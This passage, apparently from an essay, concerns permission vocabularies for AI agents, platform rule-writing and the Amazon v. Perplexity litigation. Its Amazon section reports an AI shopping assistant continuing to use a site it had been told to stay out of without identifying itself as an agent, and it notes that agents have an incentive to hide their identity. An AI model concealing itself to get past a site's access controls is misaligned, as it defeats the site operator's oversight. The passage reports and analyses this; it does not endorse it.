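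Chang and Smith also describe a trade-off between how many people a message reaches and how much it can convey in a few words. Members of a close-knit group can use shorthand that outsiders wouldn't understand. The hotels on one Lisbon street may all know what "the usual late arrival" means, but a traveller's agent from Oslo won't. If the custom spreads, somebody has to define the phrase explicitly, for example as "arrival until 02:00 without losing the room".

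### Adding one permission

The designers of a permission vocabulary can build in a similar safety valve. Suppose the hotel's booking conditions include a binding arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Such clauses are common in American contracts. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, for example, mentions one in its agreement with sellers. The traveller's agent has authority to book a room, but may it give up her right to go to court?

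A group of hotels could begin with a *private extension*, a term that isn't on the common list and is clearly marked as private. Its name could start with the group's web domain, as AP2 recommends, for example `lisbon-hotels.example/accept-arbitration`. Because the term grants a power, a hotel that doesn't recognise it can safely ignore it. The agent then can't accept an arbitration clause at that hotel, so the hotel must drop the clause or ask the traveller herself.

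Temporary names tend to become permanent. Engineers used to begin the names of experimental fields in emails and web messages with "X-". When an experiment succeeded, software often had to support both the old name and a new official one, and in 2012 the IETF advised against the practice. The arbitration term would be better with a permanent name and a separate record of whether it is experimental.

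If other hotels want the term, its authors could enter it in a *public register*. The organisation that keeps the register might accept any entry with a unique name, or ask an expert to review the definition first. An expert would probably want to know whether the power includes giving up group lawsuits, and where hearings may take place. The entry might then read:

```
term       ACCEPT-ARBITRATION
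kind       power
allows     agreeing that an arbitrator decides disputes
           about this booking
limits     highest claim covered; country of hearing
excludes   claims for injury; giving up group lawsuits
status     provisional, review on 1 January 2029
```

The register makes the term easy to find, but hotels needn't support it. Adding it to the common list would require every hotel to do so. Suppose support costs each hotel 40 euros in programming, and each use saves 5 euros of staff time. If only 300 hotels adopt the term, they spend 12,000 euros in total and recover the money after 2,400 uses. If all 10,000 hotels must support it, they spend 400,000 euros and need 80,000 uses. A trial as a private extension would show whether that many uses are likely.

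The list's editors could then publish a new *version* that includes the term. This is risky if they also change an old term. Suppose version 1 defined MAKE-BOOKING without mentioning arbitration, and some hotels assumed it covered everything in their standard conditions. In version 2, the editors exclude arbitration from MAKE-BOOKING and make it a separate power. A hotel with old software would read a version 2 grant too broadly, and might hold the traveller to a clause that her agent had no authority to accept. Each grant must therefore state its version, and software must reject grants whose version it doesn't support. Better still, the editors could give the narrower booking power a new name, so that no term ever changes meaning.

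The traveller might instead want to forbid arbitration in a grant that would otherwise allow it. NO-ARBITRATION would be a restriction, so the format has to mark it as *critical*, like the critical fields in website certificates. An issuer could misuse this mark by applying it to every minor preference, and hotels would then refuse grants they could have handled. Reserving the mark for restrictions would prevent some of that.

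Finally, unused terms can *expire*. If hardly anyone has used ACCEPT-ARBITRATION by the 2029 review, the editors could tell issuers to stop including it, and hotels could remove the code that handles it once the last grants had run out. But a term may be worth keeping even if very few grants include it, such as a power to consent to emergency surgery.

A definition also can't make an arbitration clause enforceable. The editors can define what an agent may agree to, but the effect of the agreement depends on the law. In the European Union, for example, a clause that forces a consumer into arbitration may be unfair and therefore not binding, even if her agent had clear permission to accept it.

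### Who gains from writing the rules?

Merrill and Smith doubt that private organisations could standardise property forms. Most owners would gain too little to take part, the law would have to protect the organisations' marks from imitators, and marking ordinary belongings would cost more than it was worth. People would also have to find out which private system a right belonged to. Some of these problems are smaller for AI agents. A signed grant can include the name of its vocabulary at almost no cost, and a card network handles enough purchases to gain a lot from a common standard. But if several formats compete, shops still have to work out which system they are dealing with.

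| Author | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can bind everyone and decide who bears a loss | Slow to correct a technical mistake |
| Court | Settles what a disputed term means | Acts only after a dispute, one case at a time |
| Standards body | Publishes one text and can revise it in versions | Can't make anyone use it |
| Industry consortium | Members can put a new term to use quickly | Members may write terms that suit themselves |
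| Dominant platform | Can change the rules for millions of people at once | Its own profits may depend on the rules |

Dominant platforms are already writing rules for agents. Amazon's March 2026 update to its agreement with sellers added a definition of "Agent" and a separate Agent Policy. Amazon treated sellers' continued use of its selling services as acceptance. Digiday reports that Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops, added a policy to its merchants' `robots.txt` files. Shopify requires agents that buy for people to include a step where a human reviews the purchase, and it directs their developers to its own checkout technology. The review may protect customers, but steering developers to Shopify's checkout also brings it business.

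Amazon has a financial reason to keep shopping agents out, because they can skip the sponsored listings that bring in advertising money. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at roughly 68.6 billion dollars. Amazon may also have sound security reasons. Neither the agent's user nor an outsider can easily tell which reason matters more.

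### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is an example of a user and a website disagreeing about whether an agent may use the site. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. It sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, but the assistant continued to shop there without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself.

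Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that an agent may break these laws by entering users' accounts on a website that prohibits this, even with the user's permission. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

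On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the federal law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so on these facts it was the user who accessed the store, with the assistant's help. The judge also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

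Judge Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court, so it doesn't give users a general right to send agents wherever they like. The judge left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant differently, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

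Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. The Perplexity suit is now back in the district court, where the contract arguments may matter more than the hacking laws.

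A better permission vocabulary wouldn't settle this dispute, because a user can't consent on a website's behalf. The dispute also gives agents a reason to hide their identity, since websites may block those that disclose it, much as an accurate P3P policy could get a website's cookies blocked. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if websites needed a good reason to refuse those that did.

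### Platform control, user control and certification

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind. It defines a delegation right as a user's authority to let an automated agent act in her name in her own account, doing only what she may already do there. She can revoke the delegation at any time. The right wouldn't cover bypassing security checks or exposing other people's data.

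Their economic model has a user, an agent supplier and a platform. Each first makes investments that are worth most in this relationship and that a contract can't fully specify, such as the supplier adapting its agent to one shop's website. The parties then bargain over the gains, which the model divides by the *Shapley value*. This gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The rules about who controls access change what each party could get without an agreement, but not what the technology can do.

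Some invented figures show how this works. A shopping agent would produce gains of 90, but the supplier must first spend 35 adapting it to the shop. If the platform controls access, nothing happens unless all three agree. Each party then gets 30, so the supplier would lose 5 and doesn't build the agent. If the user controls access, she and the supplier can produce 60 without the platform's cooperation:

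```
platform control:  supplier's share = 90 / 3         = 30
user control:      platform's share = (90 - 60) / 3  = 10
                   supplier's share = (90 - 10) / 2  = 40
```

The supplier now builds the agent. Suppose the agent causes an expected harm of 10, of which 1 falls on the supplier and 9 on other customers. A safety measure that costs 3 would prevent all of it, but the supplier has no reason to pay for it because it would save the supplier only 1.

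Under Zhang and Xu's third arrangement, *certified delegation*, the platform may not refuse an agent merely because it is automated if the agent meets a set standard. The standard could cover the user's authorisation, revocation, records, request rates, data use and security. The platform may still refuse agents that fail. In the example, the supplier has to adopt the safety measure to get in:

| Who controls access | Supplier's gain | Total gain |
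|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0 (no agent) | 0 |
| User | 40 − 35 − 1 = 4 | 90 − 35 − 10 = 45 |
| User, for certified agents only | 40 − 35 − 3 = 2 | 90 − 35 − 3 = 52 |

In Zhang and Xu's model, user control is better than certification when the user's and supplier's contributions create most of the value, and platform control is better when the main concern is other people's privacy or the safety of the whole system. Certification reduced losses in their simulations, but only under parameter values that they chose, which they present as illustrations rather than estimates for any real dispute. The results therefore can't show whether Amazon should admit Perplexity's agent.

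Certification also gives much of the power to whoever sets the standard. In the example, the supplier of a certified agent gains only 2. If the certifier added paperwork that cost another 3, the supplier would give up, and the gain of 52 would disappear. A platform with its own shopping agent might welcome that. A supplier with millions of users could spread the cost over them and would hardly be affected. The certifier should therefore be independent of the companies it judges, publish its reasons for refusing an agent, and let suppliers appeal.

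### What have public bodies done?

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the public work. It develops technical standards but doesn't generally regulate companies. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that NIST's paper identified five areas to work on but gave no guidance on implementing them. They also found no federal law on AI identity.

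The European Union has gone further with identity than with agents' permissions. Its rules require member states to provide digital identity wallets, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the designers intended them for citizens, not AI agents. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, but according to the survey it doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. The closest European counterpart to a public permission list is the taxonomy for the digital company power of attorney, which covers people who represent companies.

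Singapore added guidance on securing AI agents in October 2025 and published a governance framework for them in January 2026. Otsuka and colleagues found no country that had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Standards bodies could agree on what MAKE-BOOKING means without waiting for a liability framework, but that agreement wouldn't establish who pays when an agent makes a mistake.
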